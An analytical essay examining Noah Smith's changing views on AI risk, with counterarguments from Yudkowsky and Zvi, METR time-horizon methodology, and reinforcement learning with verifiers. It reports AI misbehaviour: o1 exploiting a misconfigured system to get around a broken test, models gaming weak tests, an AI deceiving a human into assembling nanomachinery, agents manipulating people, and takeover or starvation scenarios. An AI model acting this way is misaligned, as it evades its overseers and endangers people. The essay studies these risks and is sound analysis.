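Smith summarized his reason in February 2026. He argued that an AI advanced enough to fully control the physical world would already have understood that peaceful coexistence and "positive-sum interaction" are a better long-term bet than genocide. An interaction is positive-sum if it creates an overall gain, so that everyone involved can benefit. He added that smarter humans and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and that he "sort of" expected the same from smarter AI.

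Peace can be positive-sum and still be worse for the stronger side than taking everything. For example, peaceful trade might give the AI a gain of 6 and people a gain of 4, while seizing everything would give the AI 8 and people nothing. Trade creates more in total, 10 against 8, but the AI does better by seizing. Peace is better for the AI only if fighting would cause it heavy losses, or if people supply something it can't get more easily elsewhere. In 2025 AI still depended on people to mine minerals, make chips and keep power stations running. But Smith's argument is meant to protect people from an AI that no longer needs them, when their labor is worth least to it. In the same February post, he wrote that an AI that controlled the whole chain from mines to robots could safely dispense with humanity.

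Another problem is that his evidence comes from humans and may not apply to AI. People who become smarter or richer can still feel sympathy, still live among others of roughly equal strength, and still face the police if they turn violent. A rich country also has more to lose in a war. These may be the reasons intelligence and wealth go with peacefulness, and an AI need not share any of them. Smith himself had warned in 2023 that abilities found together in humans need not be found together in a machine, and the same might be true of intelligence and peacefulness.

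The historical record is also mixed. The European settlers who took Native American land came from richer and more technically advanced societies, and Smith himself used them as an analogy for an AI that conquers humanity. When he spoke to Shapira in 2026, he described a pattern in which a new technology does great harm before people learn to control it. Industrial technology helped kill more than 60 million people in the early 1940s, and large wars later became less likely. Industrial societies first cut down forests and poisoned rivers, then began to replant trees and worry about insects and coral.

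The environmental example supports Smith's case better than the wars do, because insects and corals cannot bargain or fight back, yet rich societies started to protect them. But the protection came too late for many species, and an AI that learned to value people only after an early destructive period might have none left to protect.

A mind also doesn't have to want what it understands to be good. Yudkowsky often illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and people now understand this but still use contraception. A superintelligence could similarly understand what its makers had hoped for and be indifferent to it. Smith and Shapira had disagreed in December 2025 on a closely related question, whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would modify itself to become good, or at least harmless.

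Smith can avoid part of this objection, because an AI does not need to be kind to see that cooperation benefits it. A perfectly selfish AI would cooperate as long as it gained by doing so, but people could not rely on it after that. A defender could argue that there are objective moral truths and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on them. Philosophers have disputed both claims for centuries, and Smith's summary does not depend on them.

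### The harmless stoner

Smith also argued that a superintelligence might leave people alone because it might not want very much. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025). Smith began with the worry that a superintelligent AI could use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals, and so might leave people to starve. Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, which means that however much a person has, some small change would make them better off. This assumption fails at a bliss point, where a person already has everything they could want. Smith argued that an AI able to rewrite its own utility function, which ranks possible outcomes by preference, could take itself directly to a bliss point and would then have no use for unlimited energy or land.

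Smith suggested that developers might align a fairly smart AI by letting it change its own utility function, so that it could become a "harmless stoner" instead of pursuing anything in the outside world. He thought humans were already moving in this direction, even though they can't edit their desires, because people in richer societies have stopped buying ever more goods and spend more on services. He also wanted to reduce the competition for resources directly by speeding up the development of outer space, which is much less hostile to computers and robots than to people. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were already trying to put data centers there.

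Zvi attacked all of this the same month in *AI 147 flash forward* (2025). His main objection is that an AI would have to choose the new utility function while it still had the old one. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips and expects to make a billion if it keeps that goal. If it rewrites itself to be content with none, it will make none. It will refuse, because the change is a disaster by the goal it has when it decides. Zvi referred to a well-known thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to commit murder. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, even though the pill would leave him happy to kill them.

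The objection does not apply to an AI whose goal is already to maximize some internal score. That AI might well set its score to the maximum and stop, which researchers call wireheading. Zvi replied that a developer who built such an AI would have made a serious alignment mistake. The AI would also be useless and unable to defend itself, so people would switch it off and try again, or some other system would take its resources. An AI smart enough to expect this would have a reason to protect its score from anyone who might interfere, which could require a lot of energy and land.

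Smith's claim about human consumption is also weaker than it looks. Zvi replied that people in rich countries now spend a larger share of their money on services but still consume more physical goods than before, particularly once imports are included, and that services use materials too. Even if each consumer reached a limit, total consumption could keep growing with the number of consumers, and an AI could copy itself far faster than people have children.

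Zvi thought that expanding into space would at best delay the problem, because energy and money can move between uses and people will use AI to compete with each other for resources. He also reported researcher Anders Sandberg's view that data centers in orbit are difficult but feasible, and unlikely to make economic sense within ten years.

Zvi was scornful throughout, and said he would have objected less if Smith had presented the ideas as first thoughts. *AI 147 flash forward* also repeats Rob Wiblin's complaint that Cowen regularly criticizes AI safety researchers for not publishing in academic journals, yet promoted a blog post that peer reviewers would severely criticize. That is a fair criticism of Cowen, but it doesn't show whether Smith is right.

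### Yudkowsky on sunlight and trade

Yudkowsky had considered contented AI a year earlier, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he wrote, the company would call it a failure and build another. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. For Smith's argument to hold, every superintelligence anyone built would have to be like his stoner, but every company would have a financial reason to build something more ambitious. Yudkowsky added that a lazy AI might create a hardworking successor to serve it, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wanted.

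Yudkowsky had written the essay against technology enthusiasts who argued that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light if it left a gap for us. He compared this with the same fraction of the luxury goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he put at $170 billion. That comes to about $77. Arnault could give $77 to anyone who asked, but he doesn't, because being able to afford it doesn't give him a reason to do it.

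Yudkowsky then turned to the idea at the center of Smith's jobs post. He accepted that both sides gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, and illustrated this with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, they can swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

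The calculation assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. If Freedonia could easily remove the Sylvanians and settle its own workers on their land, the settlers would need only 26 hours to make what the Sylvanians make in 50. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, whereas conquest gives it a second territory as productive as the first. Yudkowsky gave the example of Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. For trade to protect humanity, a superintelligence would have to gain more from what people do with their sunlight than from using that sunlight directly, which Yudkowsky thought would be strange.

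Yudkowsky and Smith agree about much of the economics. Both mention horses and the glue factory, and six months before Yudkowsky's essay Smith had warned that people might lose a bidding war for energy. But Smith was counting on governments to step in. Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence more powerful than any government, so nobody could enforce people's claim to land and sunlight.

Yudkowsky also had to explain why an AI would bother to take the last bit of sunlight. His evidence came from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. In one, the model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test had kept the target from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the text. Yudkowsky argued that developers reward models for solving hard problems,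 and so produce models that "go hard", meaning that they keep looking for another way. The episode is good evidence that training can make a model persistent in pursuing an assigned goal, but much weaker evidence that a model will acquire a goal that has no limit, which it would need in order to have a reason to take all the Sun's light.

### What Smith's side can answer

Yudkowsky's essay explicitly aims only to refute the claim that the size of the solar system makes us safe even if superintelligences do not care about people. He granted that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

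If keeping humanity alive takes so little of an AI's income, a very slight concern for people might be enough. An AI that gave our survival one billionth of the weight in its decisions would have reason to leave the gap, because doing so would reduce its income by less than half a billionth. Developers train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the systems could plausibly end up with some concern for people. Yudkowsky denies that anyone knows how to instill it. The concern might also be for something other than our actual lives. An AI that was a little fond of people might be satisfied with a small population in a reserve, or might prefer to breed a more convenient kind of human.

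Smith's defenders can also compare AI to other powerful newcomers, such as genetically enhanced humans. Most people would probably expect enhanced humans to trade and compromise with everyone else, even if they became far more intelligent than the rest of us. The comparison shows that a large gap in intelligence does not have to end in violence. But enhanced humans would grow up in human families and have human emotions. An AI would have neither unless its developers succeeded in giving it something equivalent, and the comparison is not evidence that they will.

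Smith told Shapira that he expected many superintelligences rather than one, which suggests another possible reply. If there were many, none could ignore the others. An AI that exterminated people as soon as they became useless would alarm every AI that might one day be the weaker party, and a general rule against seizing property would protect them all. This is a better basis for coexistence than human labor, because the rule could remain valuable to the AIs even after people had nothing left to sell. But the AIs might agree on a rule that covered only themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European powers reduced the danger of war among themselves by settling how each could claim land in Africa, without inviting any African state.

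## February 2026: the post saying humans are no longer in charge

In December 2025 Smith had argued that a superintelligence would probably leave people in peace. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, published on 13 February 2026, he discussed how much say people would have in such a world. He wrote in the subtitle that humanity's destiny was "(mostly) out of our hands", but later said that a bad mood had made the post gloomier than his usual view.

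Smith opened the post with a story about his rabbit, which accidentally bit his finger while trying to move a towel with its teeth. He treated the bite with ointment and a band-aid, but a tiger would have killed him. People sensibly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, he wrote, so that they can train the animals and restrain them if necessary. Nobody had needed to think about intelligence this way, because humans had been the most intelligent beings on the planet for all of recorded history. He expected that to end within a couple of years, and thought it arguably already had.

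### Intelligence judged by results

Smith expected some readers to object that AI does not really think. He answered that "intelligence is as intelligence does". He compared AI to submarines, which outrun any fish without paddling with fins, and airplanes, which fly higher than any bird without flapping their wings. In his view, AI may never think as people do but could still be better at the things people use thinking for.

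In 2023 Smith had warned readers not to assume that an AI had a general mind because it could converse fluently. By 2026 he was judging AI on mathematics, graduate coursework and software, a much broader test. He conceded that humans still did some mental work better, and that AI lacked long-term memory and could not learn on the fly, but he expected engineers to solve both of those problems.

The vehicles illustrate his point about performance, but they expose a gap in his argument, because a machine can beat every living thing at some activity without being in command of anything. A submarine is faster than a fish, but a captain decides where it goes. Smith's other image, the tiger, fills this gap only by assuming that AI acts for itself, as a tiger does.

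### Mathematics, code and money

Smith's mathematical examples are his strongest. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems have known solutions, but Smith added that AI was also solving difficult open problems "all on its own". He correctly observed that most people can't do any of this, but his conclusion is about humankind as a whole. To outclass humankind, AI would also have to beat the best mathematicians and the institutions that can put thousands of people to work on one problem.

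Smith wrote that people were telling AI agents what program they wanted and getting back a finished one. He cited Spotify's co-CEO, who said the company's best developers no longer wrote code. This is an executive's account of his own company, and it doesn't address who decides what to build. Smith also noted that human engineers were still checking AI's work.

He also reported that CNBC journalists with no coding experience had vibe-coded a clone of the work management tool Monday, and that Monday's stock price "promptly crashed". The clone is good evidence that amateurs could now make working software. The fall in the stock price is weaker evidence, because investors may have had other reasons to sell and their expectations may be wrong. A business that pays for such a tool also pays for security, support and years of stored data, which a clone doesn't provide.

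Smith then claimed that AI was increasingly writing the next version of itself and that humans "may not be in the loop for very much longer". The first claim was well founded. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research. The second claim was a forecast. Three weeks after Smith's post, Ajeya Cotra of METR made a related forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that an AI company could fire every researcher and engineer and lose only a quarter of its speed. She thought this much more likely within three to five years, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity. But for the first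 time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out for the current year.

Finally, Smith reproduced a Bloomberg chart of planned spending on AI, which he said far exceeded everything the world had spent on it so far. He expected this to matter because AI's abilities grow with computing power. Researchers have found that a language model's errors fall predictably as computing power rises. But each further cut of the same proportion takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a huge increase in spending does not imply an equally huge increase in ability. Smith also expected AI to find better algorithms, which would get better results from the same chips.

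### How METR measures a time horizon

Smith cited a chart from METR as evidence that AI could handle longer tasks. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and explained how METR calculates it.

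The researchers began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

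METR timed the tasks by paying professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt them. The paper uses more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

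chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance of success is 50 percent. For example, a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a typical value of β would have an 80 percent chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50 percent on a two-hour task and 23 percent on an eight-hour task.

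The error bars come from calculating the horizon 10,000 times. Each time, a computer draws a new random sample of the tasks and attempts, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. The bars span the middle 95 percent of the results, so they are wide if the horizon changes a lot depending on which tasks are in the sample.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's score, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's score in the same direction. ErnestScribbler checked the trend independently in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in those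 timings could change individual horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of the measure

When Smith published his post, the newest estimate on METR's website was for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* gives it as 394 minutes, or about six and a half hours. The better-known estimate came a week later, on 20 February, when METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March, Cotra reports, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model and cut the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

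The apparent leap from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 was far too uncertain to show that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough, because the interval for Opus 4.6 started below the estimate for GPT-5.2. *AGI Progress Journal* nevertheless inferred a breakthrough after calculating from the two estimates that the horizon was now doubling every 49 days.

The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. By then it was using a larger set, but only 19 tasks took people longer than eight hours, and METR had actual human timings for just five of those. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four every time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated". New tasks are expensive to make, since someone has to pay professionals to spend days on each. One reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post about this problem, estimated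 that the existing timings took several researcher-years of work.

METR's staff also warn against common misreadings of the chart. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the METR researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph". Smith defined the measure correctly but introduced it as evidence that AI could now work on a task for a long time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

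The people METR timed are also slower than experienced employees, because they start each task with no background. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly what a new freelancer could do in two hours.

Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous model, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Smith's prediction that companies would stop checking AI's code depends on the higher success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent but had grown about as fast, doubling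 every 204 days compared with every 207 days at 50 percent.

METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a fair criticism of using the horizons as a guide to ordinary work, but it is a weaker criticism of the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier tasks.

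### The measure in late 2026

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then built much longer tasks, and on 20 November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's middle forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. Smith had written in February that there was no sign of a slowdown, and there was still none in November.

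The same update included tasks that require judgment, and AI did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no comparable way to check whether a research idea is promising.

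Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models work that the research group Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), who later discussed biosecurity with Smith, compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their own companies. One extrapolation of METR's chart implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

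Naam compares against an extrapolation from other test scores, not METR's own measurements. If some requests inside these companies are impossible for anyone, an 80 percent standard would also make even an excellent worker look weak. But the gap is so large that these objections probably explain only part of it. By late 2026 AI was far ahead of most people at tasks with checkable answers, and companies still needed humans to decide which tasks were worth doing.

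### From more capable to in control

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. Even a perfect measure of ability would not show who is in charge. Smith needs further premises to conclude that humanity no longer decides its own future because AI outperforms people.

The cleverest people rarely rule other humans. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians who knew much less physics decided how to use it. Humans can keep tigers in zoos, even though tigers are much stronger, because people can plan, build fences and cooperate. This makes Smith's analogy more worrying than he made it, since humans would lose that same advantage to AI. However, the physicists were only a little cleverer than the politicians and shared a society with them. How much power AI gains from its abilities may depend on how large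 the gap becomes.

Disempowerment also requires people to hand over decisions, and Smith made a good case in the free part of his post that they will. He argued that checking AI's code would become uneconomical as the code improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $200 and catches every mistake, and that one program in 20 contains a mistake that would cost the company $10,000. A review then prevents $500 in losses on average. If AI improves until only one program in 200 has such a mistake, a review prevents only $50 in losses on average, and the company will stop paying for it.

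By the same arithmetic, people would keep control longest where mistakes are most expensive, such as in power stations. If each mistake cost $1 million, a review would save $5,000 on average even at the lower error rate, so companies that pay for the damage themselves should keep humans involved. If the damage falls on strangers, companies will stop checking too early.

Handing over a decision is also different from losing control of it. A company can delegate its accounts and later dismiss the accountant. The loss is permanent only if something stops people from taking decisions back, and the most likely obstacle is competition. A software company that returned to human programmers would have far higher costs than its rivals. Smith made this argument only about software in the post's opening, but later that month he wrote that "brute economic forces" would remove humans from any process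 they could be removed from.

Governments can resist such forces by imposing the same rule on every competitor. Airlines still employ two pilots per flight because regulators require it, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Such rules are much harder to enforce between countries, where a general who insists on approving every decision may fear an enemy who doesn't. The opening of the post discusses neither regulation nor military rivalry, so it doesn't show that people will be unable to keep making the most important decisions.

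Smith also expected investment in robots to give AI more control of the physical world, but he offered no evidence for this in the post's opening. Later that month he wrote that robotics was still rudimentary and that AI would need humans to act on its behalf for years. The state of robotics matters more for extermination than for disempowerment, because an AI would need robots to survive without people but could govern people without them, just as a chief executive runs a factory without touching a machine.

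People could lose control even while keeping all their formal powers. For example, a mayor might ask an AI to write the city budget each year. She can reject it, but it is better than anything her staff can write, and she can no longer follow the reasoning behind it, so she always signs it and decides very little herself.

Smith's largest unstated premise is that AI would be acting for itself. In his post, he describes AI replacing humanity at the top. If AI systems obey their owners, those owners control humanity's destiny, and most people lose power to other people. This could be just as bad for those at the bottom, but it calls for different remedies, such as antitrust law and limits on what governments may do with AI.

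Whether a friendly superintelligence would disempower anyone depends partly on what freedom is. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, so even a slave with a kind master is unfree. On this view, humans would lose their freedom as soon as AI could overrule them, even if it never did. The image of sleeping next to a tiger fits this idea well, but it also suggests a different worry, that AI might kill people, which Smith still thought unlikely.

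### AI as a guardian

The full post ended more hopefully. According to Smith's later summary, he suggested that a superintelligence would save humanity from low fertility, "fascist overlords" and the end of scientific discovery by humans. His model was again Banks's Culture, where AIs govern and look after people.

These hopes assume that humanity was already in trouble. Smith had written in December that people might dwindle in comfort as birth rates fell. In science, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have found that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress requires ever more researchers and the population is shrinking, human science will eventually slow down. AIs that do research could fix this without having power over anyone, so it is a reason to build capable AI but not to put it in charge.

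Protection from tyrants is different, because a dictator would have AI too. An AI that always obeyed its user would serve a dictator as faithfully as it served anyone else. To save people from him, it would have to refuse his orders and perhaps remove him from power, so it would need good values of its own and the strength to act on them. Smith's hope therefore depends on the same assumption as his December case for peaceful coexistence, that a very intelligent AI would be benevolent.

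Smith compared this future to a "much nicer, more enlightened version" of how the United States treats Native Americans today. He meant this to be hopeful, but Native American nations have treaties with the United States and can sue the government when it breaks them. Smith's summary includes nothing similar that people could use against an AI that stopped looking after them.

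## Late February 2026: how Smith explained his change of mind

After the 13 February post, readers wrote to ask Smith what had changed his mind. He had said in 2023 that LLMs would not destroy humanity, and only two months before the post he had said that a superintelligence would probably leave people in peace. Smith replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, probably in the third week of February 2026, since he called the earlier post a few days old.

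Smith said he had sounded gloomier about AI superseding humanity because his rabbit was sick and he was grumpy, and that his beliefs on the subject had not changed. But he said he had become much more worried about a catastrophe "that would kill us instead of just rendering us comfortably impotent".

The first answer doesn't explain why Smith's expectations about timing also changed. A bad mood over his rabbit's health could make the same future look sadder, but it wouldn't make him expect that future sooner. In 2023 he thought a machine with the full range of human abilities might never exist. In February 2026 he thought AI would overtake people within a couple of years, if it hadn't already. It is easy to accept that humanity will give way to a successor "at some point" if that may be centuries away.

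### A chatbot is one use of a language model

Smith still defends most of his 2023 post. He argues that the LLMs of that time could only talk to people, so they could end humanity only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching them how. He thinks the post would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He had judged LLMs by one product, the chatbot, which is only a user interface. Developers can connect the LLM behind it to many other things.

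Smith says he overlooked that code is a language, so LLMs can write it. Computers run banks, laboratories and factories, so a system that only produces text can affect all of these once a computer executes the text. Smith calls this oversight "a big miss" and adds that code should be easier for a machine to learn than English because a computer can check whether code works.

Changing the word would not have fully fixed the post, because the chatbots of early 2023 could already write short programs, which users copied and ran.

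Smith also defends himself by comparing his 2023 post with what Yudkowsky had written a year earlier. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a powerful AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds more advanced machinery. Smith describes this as an AI teaching people to make nanomachinery, and concludes that his own thinking was not far behind. But the person with the beaker learns nothing and doesn't know that an AI placed the order. The AI carries out its own plan through ordinary online services, which Smith had said an LLM could not do. Yudkowsky was writing about a much more powerful system than the LLMs of 2022, so he had not predicted that those LLMs would do it either.

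### How checkable answers produced coding agents

In a footnote, Smith says that vibe-coding required technical advances that came after his 2023 post. He thinks the most important was reinforcement learning with a verifier, which made it worthwhile to give a model more computing power while it answers.

An LLM first learns to predict text, so it learns to write code as people do, with the same kinds of mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and a training program rewards the better ones. For the first chatbots, developers mostly asked people which of two answers they preferred. This was slow and expensive, and it rewarded answers that looked good. A verifier is a program that checks the answer itself. It can compare the final number in a math problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests.

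One round of training on a programming problem might go as follows:

1. The model receives a problem, such as writing a function that sorts a list of dates.
2. It writes several different solutions. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The verifier runs each solution and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely and solutions like the failures become less likely.

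In a common version of the method, the size of the adjustment for each solution depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

advantage = *r* − mean(*r*)

If two solutions out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need huge numbers of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

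Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. It becomes more likely to do whatever leads to correct answers, which often means writing out intermediate steps, checking them and going back after a mistake. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, the model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent, and its answers became much longer. Longer reasoning takes more computation, but a model trained this way gets more problems right when it has more time to reason.

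Automatic checks also help after training. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts, and a test can pick out a correct one, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 89 percent. An agent can do better than trying again blindly, because it can run its program, read the error message and correct the line that failed.

This largely explains why AutoGPT disappointed people in 2023 and agents impressed Smith three years later. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. If it also notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will finish the job correctly 90 percent of the time.

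The training rewards only what the verifier checks. A program can pass every test and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for, and a model can learn tricks that satisfy a badly written test without doing the job. Smith acknowledged a related limit in *The Verification Crisis*, an episode of Bowne-Anderson and Gilchrist's podcast, when he told them that in many fields agents are better at producing work than at verifying it.

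### Which jobs lose their human checkers

Generalizing from coding, Smith expects that having a person check or approve AI's work will eventually stop being worthwhile wherever three conditions hold: data is plentiful, a check can show whether the output is right, and nothing physical slows the work down. These conditions also indicate where he could be wrong. Routine programming meets all three. Plumbing doesn't meet the third, because someone has to crawl under the sink, even though anyone can check whether the leak has stopped. No test can show that a historian's interpretation is right, so writing history doesn't meet the second.

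Some readers thought Smith was exaggerating even about programming when he wrote that vibe-coding was many times as productive as human coding. In the comments on Noahpinion, one reader cited a randomized trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them. Another replied that the trial was out of date because it came before agents. METR had tested tools from early 2025 on 16 developers who knew their projects very well, so its result is weak evidence about the tools of 2026 or about what AI does for a beginner.

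Engineers in the comments disagreed, based on their own experience. One was running about four complex tasks in parallel and found that the agents needed help less and less often. If they needed it half as often, the engineer reasoned, one person could supervise almost twice as many tasks. Another was impressed by Claude and OpenAI's Codex but had not got either to solve a complex problem without being heavily involved. A third thought much of the excitement came from people who previously couldn't have made a simple web page. These accounts are compatible, because the engineers were doing different work and the first was judging the trend more than the current tools. They suggest that difficult software still required human involvement in February 2026, and that Smith was predicting a time when it would not.

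### Why Smith thinks a robot takeover can wait

Smith then discussed two dangers that worry him less than bioterrorism. In the first, familiar from the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, an AI decides that humanity is in the way and exterminates or enslaves people so it can turn the world into data centers. Smith thinks an AI could do this without endangering itself only if it controlled every stage of its own production: mining and refining minerals, making chips, building data centers and manufacturing the robots that do all of this. He thinks it would also need better long-term memory before it could survive permanently without people.

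Because robots are still crude, Smith expects AI to depend on humans in the physical world for years. He wants some people, and some AIs, to use that time to work out how to defend society. But he doubts that physical defenses would hold forever, since AI would probably become clever enough to get around them. For the time after they fail, he relies on his argument that a very advanced AI would prefer coexistence.

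Dependence on people restrains only an AI that wants to survive and understands what it needs. An AI that is indifferent to its own future, or that has misunderstood an order, could destroy the people who keep its power stations running. Needing human help is also a weak restraint if people don't know what they are helping with, like the person with the beaker in Yudkowsky's scenario. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) mention an incident involving Anthropic in which AI agents manipulated people. The incident does not show that an AI could run a mine or a chip factory through deceived employees, but an AI would need far less cooperation to harm people than to replace them.

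### When the farm machinery stops

The second danger, which was not on Smith's 2023 list of ways for humanity to die, is that an AI could bring down civilization by stopping the machines that produce food. Almost every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of that software soon. An AI could stop the machines by sending them a malicious update, hacking into them or erasing their software. Smith thinks people everywhere would begin to starve within a few weeks.

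Smith was embarrassed not to have thought of this earlier, because it is the plot of a story he knew, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's characters live in separate rooms, talk to each other only electronically and depend on a vast machine for everything they need.

Smith's timetable is too fast if only the farm machines fail. The world normally has several months' supply of grain in storage, and many farmers in poor countries use little machinery that runs on software. A failure during harvest would do much more damage than one in winter. His scenario is more plausible if the mills, warehouses and delivery systems fail too, because cities need the stored grain processed and delivered. One reader called the fear of vibe-coded software in farm equipment nonsensical. That may have been right about the machines of early 2026, but Smith was describing software he expected AI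 to write later.

An AI that stopped the farms on purpose would starve the people who mine its minerals and repair its data centers. The same dependence on human workers protects people from the robot takeover. Until AI can do without those workers, an accident or a human attacker is a more likely cause of a farm shutdown than a deliberate strike by AI.

### The trial on lost coding skill

Smith fears that too few people would be able to repair the software after such a failure. If AI does nearly all the programming for ten years, few people will have a reason to become good at it. He compares this to Covid, when supply chains broke down because companies had made them so efficient that they had no slack.

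As evidence he quotes a summary of a randomized trial by Anthropic. The researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, recruited 52 developers, most of them junior. They used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to complete tasks in Trio with an AI assistant and the others to write the code by hand. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

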